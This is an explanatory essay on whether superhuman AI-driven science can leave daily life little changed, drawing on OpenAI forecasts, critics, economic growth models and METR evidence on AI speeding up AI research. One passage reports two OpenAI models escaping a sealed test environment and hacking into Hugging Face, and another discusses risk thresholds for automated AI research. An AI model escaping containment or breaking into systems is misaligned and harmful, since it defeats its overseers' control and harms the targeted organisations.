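# Can superhuman science coexist with a little-changed daily life?

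## The prediction, and what "daily life" means in it

Superhuman science is research that artificial intelligence (AI) does at a level or speed no human team could match. Several companies that build AI expect it within a few years. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has also predicted that people will meanwhile go on living much as they do now. Critics doubt that both predictions can come true. They argue that a system able to do decades of research in a year would soon change who has work, who is secure and who holds power.

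AI could be superhuman in the level of its discoveries without being superhuman in speed, or the reverse. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that he would then feel able to speak of superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). His standard is about level. Forecasts of a decade's research in a year are about speed, and Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, has made one of this kind for biology. AI can also be ahead of humans in some fields and behind them in others.

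### What OpenAI and Altman predicted

Altman published an early version of the prediction in February 2025, in an essay called *Three Observations*. He asked readers to imagine a million AI agents working as junior colleagues in every field of knowledge work, but said life would go on "mostly the same in the short run". PC Gamer quoted a longer part of the passage, in which he predicted that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024, falling in love, hiking and getting into fights online. This was a modest claim, covering only how people would spend their time in a single year.

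Four months later, Altman extended his prediction to the 2030s in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). The title refers to the singularity, the moment when AI begins to improve itself and progress becomes too fast to foresee. Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He argued that AI was already helping with AI research, and that the rate of progress would be quite different if it could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. He imagined scientists solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next. Yet he wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s might "not be wildly different", because people would still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes.

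But in the next lines of the essay, Altman wrote that the 2030s would probably be unlike any earlier time in ways that also matter a great deal. He expected "whole classes of jobs going away" and a new social contract, meaning what citizens, employers and the state owe one another. The new contract would come in small steps that add up to a big change over a few decades. He thought many people would choose to live in much the same way, but some would connect their brains to computers.

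OpenAI adopted the claim as a company in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). It argued that computers had recently passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people who converse with it take it for a human, and "not much about the world changed". It expected the same over the next few years, with capabilities growing fast while day-to-day life felt "surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia. It predicted that AI would make very small scientific discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. OpenAI was much less reassuring about work, saying that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways" and that the basic socioeconomic contract might have to change.

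The Turing test is a weaker precedent than it looks. In the same statement, OpenAI called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". If most people had barely used these systems, the calm of 2025 is evidence of slow uptake and doesn't show how full use would affect society.

Altman and his company also have a stake in the forecast. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, described him as hardly a disinterested observer and his essay as an effort to persuade as well as inform. In its November statement, OpenAI asked for minimal additional regulation of almost all uses of today's AI, and a public that expects little disturbance is more likely to agree. This stake is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

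### Routines, livelihoods and conditions

"Daily life" covers at least three things, and they can change at different times.

Routines are how people spend their hours: commuting, taking children to school, cooking, watching a screen in the evening. Altman gave an example from his own life to the podcaster David Senra in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He has used computers the same way for 20 years and still scrolls through his inbox for the least painful message to open, although he has an AI agent that offers a better way. Routines will have changed little if a diary of an average day ten years from now shows roughly the same hours of sleep, paid work, housework, care and leisure as one from 2025.

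Livelihoods are people's jobs, their wages and the prices they pay. A translator whose clients switch to software has lost part of her livelihood even if her street looks the same. Here, "little changed" would mean that most adults who want a job can find one in an occupation that existed in 2025, that wages still make up about the same share of national income, and that prices move no faster than they have in recent decades.

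Conditions are the security, law and distribution of power that people live under, and most people notice them only when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and hacked into another technology company, Hugging Face, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The break-in changed what a company has to defend itself against, though it changed almost nobody's day. Conditions have changed little if criminals and hostile states can do no more harm to a household or a hospital than they could before, if courts and elections still bind the people in charge, and if no company or government has gained power over others that they cannot contest.

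Once these are separated, the prediction covers much less. Inertia is an argument about habits, so it supports the forecast for routines. Altman and OpenAI themselves expect large changes to livelihoods. At an April 2026 event, which OpenAI published as *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI*, Altman said that capitalism depends on a balance between labour and capital, and that the current system would stop working if the balance went badly wrong. He suspected that governments would somehow have to tax the work of AI instead of human income. As for conditions, OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. Altman's essay proposes a plan in which no person, company or country holds too much of the technology. He hopes for that outcome, but he does not forecast that conditions will stay as they are.

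Changes in livelihoods would also change routines. Paid work fills a large part of most adults' weeks, so when a class of jobs disappears, the people who held them spend their days differently. Most people's routines can stay the same only if jobs disappear slowly or if new ones take up similar hours. Altman expects new jobs to appear, citing how people changed jobs after the industrial revolution.

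Routines can also be the last thing to change. At the April event, Altman recalled a long walk through San Francisco in early 2020, when he already expected a lockdown but life still felt totally normal. Through the windows of bars and restaurants, he could see people breathing in each other's faces. He said he had not felt that contrast so acutely again until now, because the models had already reached a certain level and society had not digested it. Within weeks of that walk, the pandemic had upended routines in most of the world, so the normal life he saw was no sign that routines would last. The comparison therefore fits poorly with his gentler forecast.

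### A harder test

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025) that Altman had set a very low bar, since people also loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE, and plausibly in 100,000 BCE. By that standard, neither farming nor electricity made life wildly different, and Altman's sentence means little more than that people in the 2030s will be alive.

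This criticism of that sentence is right. Family love has survived every upheaval so far, so we can't use it to detect a new one. OpenAI's later claim about "day-to-day life" is somewhat easier to prove wrong, though the company never said how much change would count against it.

A harder test would look at things that do vary from one period to another and compare their changes with those of an ordinary decade. Suppose a woman falls asleep in 2025 and wakes in 2035. Could she return to her job, or a similar one, at pay that buys about as much? Would she spend her week in much the same way? Would she face the same dangers, and would the same kinds of institution have authority over her? Daily life has changed little if she has no more to get used to than someone who slept from 2015 to 2025. The prediction could fail this test, and it could fail for livelihoods or conditions but hold for routines.

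Mowshowitz also refused to count the present calm as evidence. He argued that the world would not look weird until superintelligence was built, even if we were close to building it. He disputed that people had got used to AI. In his view, they mostly ignore it because they are busy, and do not notice how much of it they leave unused.

### Altman's later remarks

In July 2026, days after the disclosure about Hugging Face, Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this with the version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book helped to popularise the term. Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, whereas Altman describes a transformation that begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal, so a normal daily life can't be evidence against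 his claim. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models in the break-in had set no goals of their own and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, also rejected the announcement. By December Altman himself was saying "We are on the eve of the singularity", as the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *Altman: We Are on the Eve of the Singularity* (2026), so his use of the word is too inconsistent to support much of a conclusion.

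His August conversation with Senra is more informative, because he admitted a mistake. He had expected disruption soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and it did not happen. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, and "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he would now withdraw. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* treated even the admission as a disguised sales pitch, because it fits the message of his 2025 essay so well.

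In the December interview, which Ifeng also published in Chinese as *Sam Altman's Latest Interview* (2026), Altman said that his sense of time had become strange, and that this feeling was stronger than any particular change in life so far. That agrees with the prediction, but one executive's impression is weak evidence about how everyone else lives. He also said that he had come, with regret, to favour limits on AI's capabilities. He said he could not confidently judge what 2029 would bring, so he is poorly placed to reassure people about the 2030s.

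### Ability, use and delay

The opposing argument is that a system able to do research in every field could also do most of what lawyers, accountants and managers do, because scientists also read, plan, write code, interpret results, argue and manage budgets. Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument at the April event. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Ecoffet expected that system to be capable of other advanced cognitive work and thought it might also speed up the arrival of still better systems. Mowshowitz wrote that AI would also do any new jobs people invent, except where the point is that a human does them. In chess, teams of a human and a machine beat machines alone for a short period, but after that the humans added nothing. The same abilities would also help anyone who wanted power, for instance by breaking into computer systems,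 and Mowshowitz doubted that ordinary people could enforce a social contract in such a world.

People who expect a calmer course can accept most of this and reply that being able to do something with AI doesn't mean people already do it. Part of their case rests on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, including the changes in habits, firms and rules that use requires. Altman gave Senra the example of Blockbuster, a chain of video shops that customers kept visiting after Netflix had begun to post DVDs to their homes. The rest of the case rests on bottlenecks, steps that can't be sped up as much as the others and so limit the whole process. If a bridge takes one year to design and three to build, an AI that designs it in an afternoon cuts the total from four years to about three, and one that does it in a second saves almost nothing more.

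OpenAI took no position on how strong these brakes are. Its November statement describes two views. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" that spreads as the printing press and the internet did, so society has time to adapt. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, and typical regulation can do little about it. The forecast that daily life will stay surprisingly constant fits the first view far better, but OpenAI made it without choosing between them.

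Slow habits also protect some parts of life better than others. A person who declines to use an AI agent for her email can still be harmed when a competitor automates her line of work or a thief uses AI to get into her bank. Bottlenecks may also ease. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman pictured humanoid robots that dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Such robots would shorten the three years it takes to build the bridge, but they would also do the work of miners, drivers and factory hands, and so change those people's livelihoods a good deal.

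## Economic models in which the slowest tasks hold everything back

An economy has many more steps than the bridge that takes a year to design and three years to build, and AI would speed up some of them far more than others. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, modeled how much that unevenness matters in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They concluded that automation will make growth accelerate, but so slowly that the gain may be hard to notice for decades. The paper is a draft, and its results have changed between versions. The numbers below are from the 29 March 2026 version unless another date is given.

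### Tasks as weak links

In the model, output comes from a long list of tasks, such as tilling soil, fitting windscreens and keeping accounts. Economists call the rule that turns inputs into output a production function. For a finite list of tasks, this one is:

Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done. The weights α₁, α₂ and so on measure how much each task matters. Z covers whatever else raises output, such as better quality or less waste. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

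Either people or machines can do a task:

Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ is the machinery that firms put into task i, and Lᵢ is the labour. A unit of machinery does mᵢ of the task, and a unit of labour does hᵢ. The plus sign means that a machine can completely replace a person within a single task, so firms use whichever costs less. Automation is the switch from labour to machinery, which includes AI.

Replacing one task with another is much harder. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes the tasks weak links. The economy needs all of them, and the scarcest one limits output however abundant the rest become. Suppose there are two equally weighted tasks and σ = 0.5. If the economy does one unit of each, output is 1. If it does a thousand units of the first and one of the second, output is just under 2, and doing more of the first can never raise it above 2.

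### What free software would be worth

Suppose that tasks making up a share s of all costs become free and unlimited overnight, while the people and machines doing everything else stay where they are. The exponent on each task is negative when σ is below 1, so a task in infinite supply adds nothing to the sum in the brackets. The sum shrinks to 1−s of its old size. The exponent outside the brackets is negative too, so a smaller sum means a larger output, which rises by a factor of:

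(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces). With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the factor is 1/0.98, so infinite free software would make the country about 2% richer. If 90% of the economy became free (s = 0.9), the same σ would give a factor of 1/0.1, making the country ten times richer.

Other values of σ change the result a great deal. The table gives the factor by which output rises.

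| σ | Software free (2% of costs) | Cognitive work free (a third) | 90% of costs free | 99% of costs free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The choice of σ hardly matters for software alone, since every value gives a gain of 6% or less. But if AI does nearly everything in the economy, the choice determines whether people become a few times richer or a million times richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Charles Jones, which assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. When AI replaces all of that labour, GDP rises by 19%, which fits σ = 0.2.

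A small rise in GDP can come with a large change in how people earn a living. Jones and Tonetti get their "third" by taking half of what the economy pays to labour, so in the second column of the table, AI does for free the work that used to earn people half of all pay. The formula also keeps all other workers in their current tasks, so the displaced accountants and programmers add nothing to output. If they could move into the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the exponent would be −1/(1−σ), and with σ = 0.3 output would rise by about 78% instead of 19%, but a large part of the workforce would have changed trades.

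AI's effect on an occupation depends on whether it takes over all of the tasks. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists. In a talk on 1 May 2026, Charles Jones pointed out that there are more radiologists than in 2016 and that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating three-quarters of a job can make the remaining quarter more valuable. Jones expected wages to fall where AI does every task, and gave Uber drivers as an example.

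### The evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.3, which they took from research on a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. A review of many such estimates argued for a mean of 0.3, and two recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. In the model, the capital-labour elasticity has to be larger than σ, because firms facing higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute. The estimates are therefore upper limits on σ. They are compatible with 0.3, but also with 0.1 or, at the upper end of the range, 0.5.

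Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Instead that share shrank, as it would if σ were below 1.

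This is good evidence that tasks are weak links, but it doesn't establish how weak they are. It also comes from an economy in which computers accounted for a few percent of income. Nobody has observed σ in an economy where 90% of costs have disappeared, and the model assumes it would be the same.

### Measuring seventy years of automation

To find out how much automation had mattered in the past, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. Official statistics don't include this. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes up the results. For the car industry, they asked it to list 100 tasks that were essential in 1950 and still are, and that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far each task was automated at ten-year intervals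 from 1957 to 2017.

For American private business, this exercise put the automated share of tasks at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took on an average of 1.7% of the tasks still done by people. Jones and Tonetti combined this with official data on output, labour and capital, and estimated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. People hardly improved at all. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

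Replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technical progress, grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Without new automation, 87% of that growth would not have happened. Better machines would have sped up the same third of tasks, while the other two-thirds held output back.

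The 87% estimate of lost growth is fragile and drops to 57% with σ = 0.1. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. They called the ChatGPT estimate the "weak link" in their results in the January 2026 version, which put the loss at essentially all growth. The counterfactual also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast with no new tasks to use them on, which they concede need not hold.

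### Two simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and ordinary production. This creates a feedback loop in which better machines speed up the research that improves them.

In their first simulation, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Compared with steady growth, incomes are only about 3% higher in 2040 and 13% higher in 2060. The woman who falls asleep in 2025 and wakes in 2035 would notice nothing unusual about the average income.

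The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when incomes are about 2.4 times what steady growth would have produced. In the slides for his May talk, Charles Jones had raised the 2040 growth figure for this scenario to 13%. Income becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy, so the date is best read as the point where growth gets too fast for the equations to describe. The simulation begins in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the long-run American rate.

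The outcome in both simulations also depends on whether some tasks always need a human. If 3% do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which humans improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year, and all income ends up going to wages. If machines can do everything, growth explodes and the share of income going to wages falls to zero. Yet in the slow simulation the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so people could live through several decades of calm growth without knowing which path they were on.

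In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that the two economists gave in February, Balsinde (2026) concluded that this delay may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and the dangers of AI itself. But Charles Jones told an audience in May that he still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Weak links inside research

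Another economist, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, applied the same reasoning to research itself. To develop a cancer drug, researchers must identify a mutation, work out the structure of a protein, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. A laboratory that does one of these steps infinitely well still has to do the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones asked how much faster research would go for the same budget.

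His main example uses the equivalent of σ = 0.5. About two-thirds of research and development spending goes to people and a third to equipment, buildings and materials. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. This is more than the factor of 1.5 in the table because a laboratory can move the money it saves to the steps that are still slow. If AI could do only half of what that third does, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

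Much larger gains come from taking over researchers' work. If machines were infinitely good and did a quarter of the tasks human researchers now do, progress would be four times as fast. If they did 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. To do a decade of research in a year, a tenfold speedup, machines would have to take over just over half of the human tasks, however good they were. If they did 80%, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines for the same speedup. All of these figures except the last are upper limits, and they assume that microscopes and particle accelerators improve without bound along with AI.

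The choice of σ has better support here than in the model of the whole economy. Benjamin Jones and a co-author had earlier estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using how the results of research teams vary with the people in them. Every estimate was below 1, and the median was about 0.5. These estimates come from differences between people, though, and machines may combine differently. Jones also offers a simpler argument from his own field, economics. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' progress in understanding the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

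Benjamin Jones expects AI to speed up science unevenly, with enormous acceleration in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest acceleration in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work. Slow progress in some areas also limits the wider economy, because people need food, housing and care as well as new mathematics and software, so overall growth depends most on the areas that advance slowly. Jones calls these two limits a "double bottleneck". This is the most precise explanation so far of how AI could do decades of research in some fields while average incomes grew much as before.

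He still thinks AI could have a large effect. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

### Will the slow tasks stay slow?

After hearing Charles Jones speak, the blogger Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that Jones's results depend on human labour remaining the scarce input. Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects general-purpose robots by about 2030, and so expects AI to outperform people by then at whichever of these tasks growth requires. On that view, growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of what AI can now do.

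The disagreement is more about dates than about the model. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising, once machines can do everything. The evidence for 2030 is thin on physical work, where it matters most. The blogger relies on the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR, and on similar trends in cognitive tests, then assumes that the pattern will extend to physical work. The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. That goes too far, because the blogger expects energy to become a limit, and an economy short of energy still has a weak link.

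Some human tasks might resist automation for reasons other than skill. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last weak link will be verification, the checking of what AI has done, and argues that even if AI carries out 99% of the work, the 1% of essential human oversight would hold back explosive growth. If that 1% is a share of costs, the table shows that the economy would still become about seven times richer at σ = 0.3 and a hundred times richer at σ = 0.5. A permanent bottleneck of this size would limit how far the economy could grow, but it would not keep daily life as it is.

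Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raised wider objections in March, in response to the January version. In the model, each new idea raises machines' productivity by the same proportion at every task. Coey pointed out that real inventors would have strong reasons to aim at the bottlenecks, because, as Charles Jones's slides describe them, weak links are the source of scarcity and therefore the tasks that earn high returns. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia modelled something like this. In their model, when tasks are hard to substitute, investment flows towards those where machines have the least data to learn from, and automation keeps rising.

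But firms have had a strong incentive to automate their most expensive human tasks since 1950, and they automated roughly 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. The objection succeeds only if AI is better than earlier research at automating the hard tasks. That may well be true, but the profit motive doesn't show that AI has this ability. The profit motive also doesn't always favour hard problems. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between safe, incremental research and riskier combinations of distant ideas. As AI takes over more research tasks, the firms at first take more risks. Past a certain point they can become cautious again, because rivals with the same tools would soon overtake any breakthrough and cut short the profits from it.

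Coey also suggested treating AI as a new kind of worker that firms can build, so that the supply of labour no longer grows slowly. On its own, this changes less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines replace people entirely within a task, and a million extra digital programmers would not ease a shortage of electricians. Digital workers would matter if they could do the tasks that now need people, which again raises the question of robots.

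A related and more serious objection from Coey is that, in Jones and Tonetti's model, better computers never make people better at the tasks they still do. An electrician whose AI assistant finds faults in half the time gets through more jobs, even though no one has automated the trade. If AI helps in this way with many of the slow tasks, Jones and Tonetti have overstated how much those tasks hold back the economy.

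### Fitting a model to the past

Coey's last objection is that numbers fitted to past decades may no longer hold once AI arrives. Economists calibrate a model by choosing parameters that make it reproduce known data, and then run it forward. Jones and Tonetti took a parameter, φ, from earlier research to express how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones. They set it at −2, which means that ideas get much harder to find as they accumulate. Coey argues that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and recombine earlier work.

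This could matter a lot, because the slow simulation is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of their feedback loop in one number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. The slow simulation has Φ = 0.95. If AI raised φ from −2 to −1 and changed nothing else, Φ would rise to about 1.4. The explosion might still be a long way off, since the computer-industry simulation has a Φ of about 2 and takes 40 years to reach it.

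Jones and Tonetti have not answered Coey directly, but their March version, released 18 days after his essay, meets part of his objection. It added the computer-industry simulation, which they describe as AI breaking with the past, and they expect reality to be a mix of such a break and continuity. But that simulation still uses a historical rate, taken from one industry between 1987 and 2017 and applied to all the others. Calibrating to those years can't show how fast machines will take over tasks once they can learn most kinds of thinking, because no such machine existed then.

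The model does show, as a matter of logic, that superhuman science need not bring explosive growth within a few years, because an economy that still needs many slow tasks will grow slowly however good its science becomes. Anyone who expects an early explosion has to hold that AI will soon take over nearly all of those tasks, or that those tasks are easier to do without than the evidence on σ suggests. The model is about output, which barely reflects several things that matter to people. Conversable Economist suggests that the main benefit of AI research could be longer and healthier lives. Charles Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner than its benefits.

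Coey admits that proposing extensions is far easier than building them, and quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Davidson and co-authors (2026) built such a model and found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

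## Economic models and arguments in which change comes fast

The model that Bazzichi and colleagues cite comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Korinek did the work at the University of Virginia and has since joined Anthropic. The model divides research into several fields, and progress in each helps the others. Better software gives chip designers better tools, better chips run more AI workers, and both raise output, which pays for more research in every field. The paper works out when these feedback loops are strong enough to produce explosive growth.

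### The condition for an explosion

The simplest case is an AI that improves itself. If A is its capability and c is a positive constant, then

growth rate of A = c × A^p

If p is below zero, each improvement makes the next one harder and growth dies away. If p is zero, growth is steady. If p is above zero, improvements come faster and faster, and A becomes infinite at a definite date. Economists call that date a singularity, a narrower use of the word than Altman's. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plainer account by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues of their own work, starts from this case and then adds chips, software and money.

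A version with only one technology shows how the additions work. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of research tasks and people do the rest, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes technology r% better. The harder ideas get to find, the lower r is. Now let technology improve by 1%. AI workers become 1% more productive, which adds f% to research effort. Output also rises, by m%, and if the extra money buys m% more AI workers, research effort gains another f × m%. After one trip round the loop, the original 1% has produced a further improvement of

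r × f × (1 + m) percent

Growth explodes if r × f × (1 + m) is greater than 1. With r = 2, f = 0.4 and m = 0.5, the technological loop alone gives r × f = 0.8, so each gain is smaller than the last. Adding the economic loop, in which output pays for research, raises the figure to 1.2, and growth explodes.

With several fields, there is one such figure for every ordered pair, because software helps chips by a different amount than chips help software. The figures form a matrix, and growth explodes if its largest eigenvalue is above 1. That eigenvalue is the factor by which gains multiply each time they pass through the whole network. Jones and Tonetti's Φ has the same threshold.

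To apply the test to a real economy, Davidson and colleagues need the share of income that goes to labour, the speed at which research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI does. With estimates from past data, the steady growth rate doubles once AI does 8% of the tasks in every sector, and growth explodes at 13%. Chip research matters most because it has become harder unusually slowly. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating a task in ordinary production.

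### Six years, if nothing gets in the way

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. It reaches a singularity within six years of AI gaining these abilities, but it doesn't predict when AI will gain them.

The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, while this simulation uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, which sets it at 1. If AI takes over tasks that make up 13% of the cost of some activity and then does a million times as much of them, output rises sixfold with σ = 1, and keeps rising as AI does more. With σ = 0.3, output can't rise more than about 6%, so each round of the feedback loop adds less as AI workers multiply, and the loop gradually weakens.

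Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks are important, though fast enough automation can offset them, since each task AI takes over is one fewer that can hold back the economy. They also concede that growth might take many decades to explode in an economy only just past the threshold. The evidence favours a σ below 1, which would make bottlenecks more severe in the real economy than in the six-year simulation. But Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario depends just as much on machines taking over tasks at roughly the old pace, and AI research is the field where that pace is most likely to have changed already.

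### Has AI research sped up?

Early in 2026, experts disagreed about what AI's growing role in AI research meant. Toner, Beers and colleagues reported in *When AI Builds AI* that some saw it as a sign of full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw a mundane extension of earlier software. Better data arrived in November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and examining records of unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers.

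METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

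Outsiders can't check that 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

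Doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster. AI improves through more computing power and better software. If software used to account for half of progress and the growth of computing has not sped up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Software research in turn needs both people's work and computing power for experiments. Cotra gave the two equal weight, so researchers must work nine times as fast to triple the pace of software progress. Allowing for uncertainty in these numbers, she put the range at four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which brought her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup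 of about twelve times.

If a tenfold gain for researchers only doubles progress, there is a bottleneck, but Cotra's formula also has a σ of 1. If people's work and experiments were weak links with equal weights and σ = 0.5, the typical value that Benjamin Jones found across the sciences, infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace of software progress. Tripling it would require a σ slightly above 0.6. So if METR's estimate and Cotra's breakdown are both about right, either experiments hold back AI research less than they do most sciences, or AI has also found ways to learn more from each experiment.

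The acceleration may have another cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), pointed out that OpenAI's scores on the same kind of index began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Nobody credited that speedup to AI assistants, which were not yet good enough to cause it. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so its doubling could have come from the same advance a year later. METR partly allows for this, giving other factors a larger role in late 2025 and crediting AI mainly with keeping up the pace since. Anthropic redacted the most important part, the reasons for that distinction.

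OpenAI's figures are even harder to interpret. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later training that teaches it to be useful. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and wrote that loss leaves out the later stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. General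 measures of ability show no matching acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long answers.

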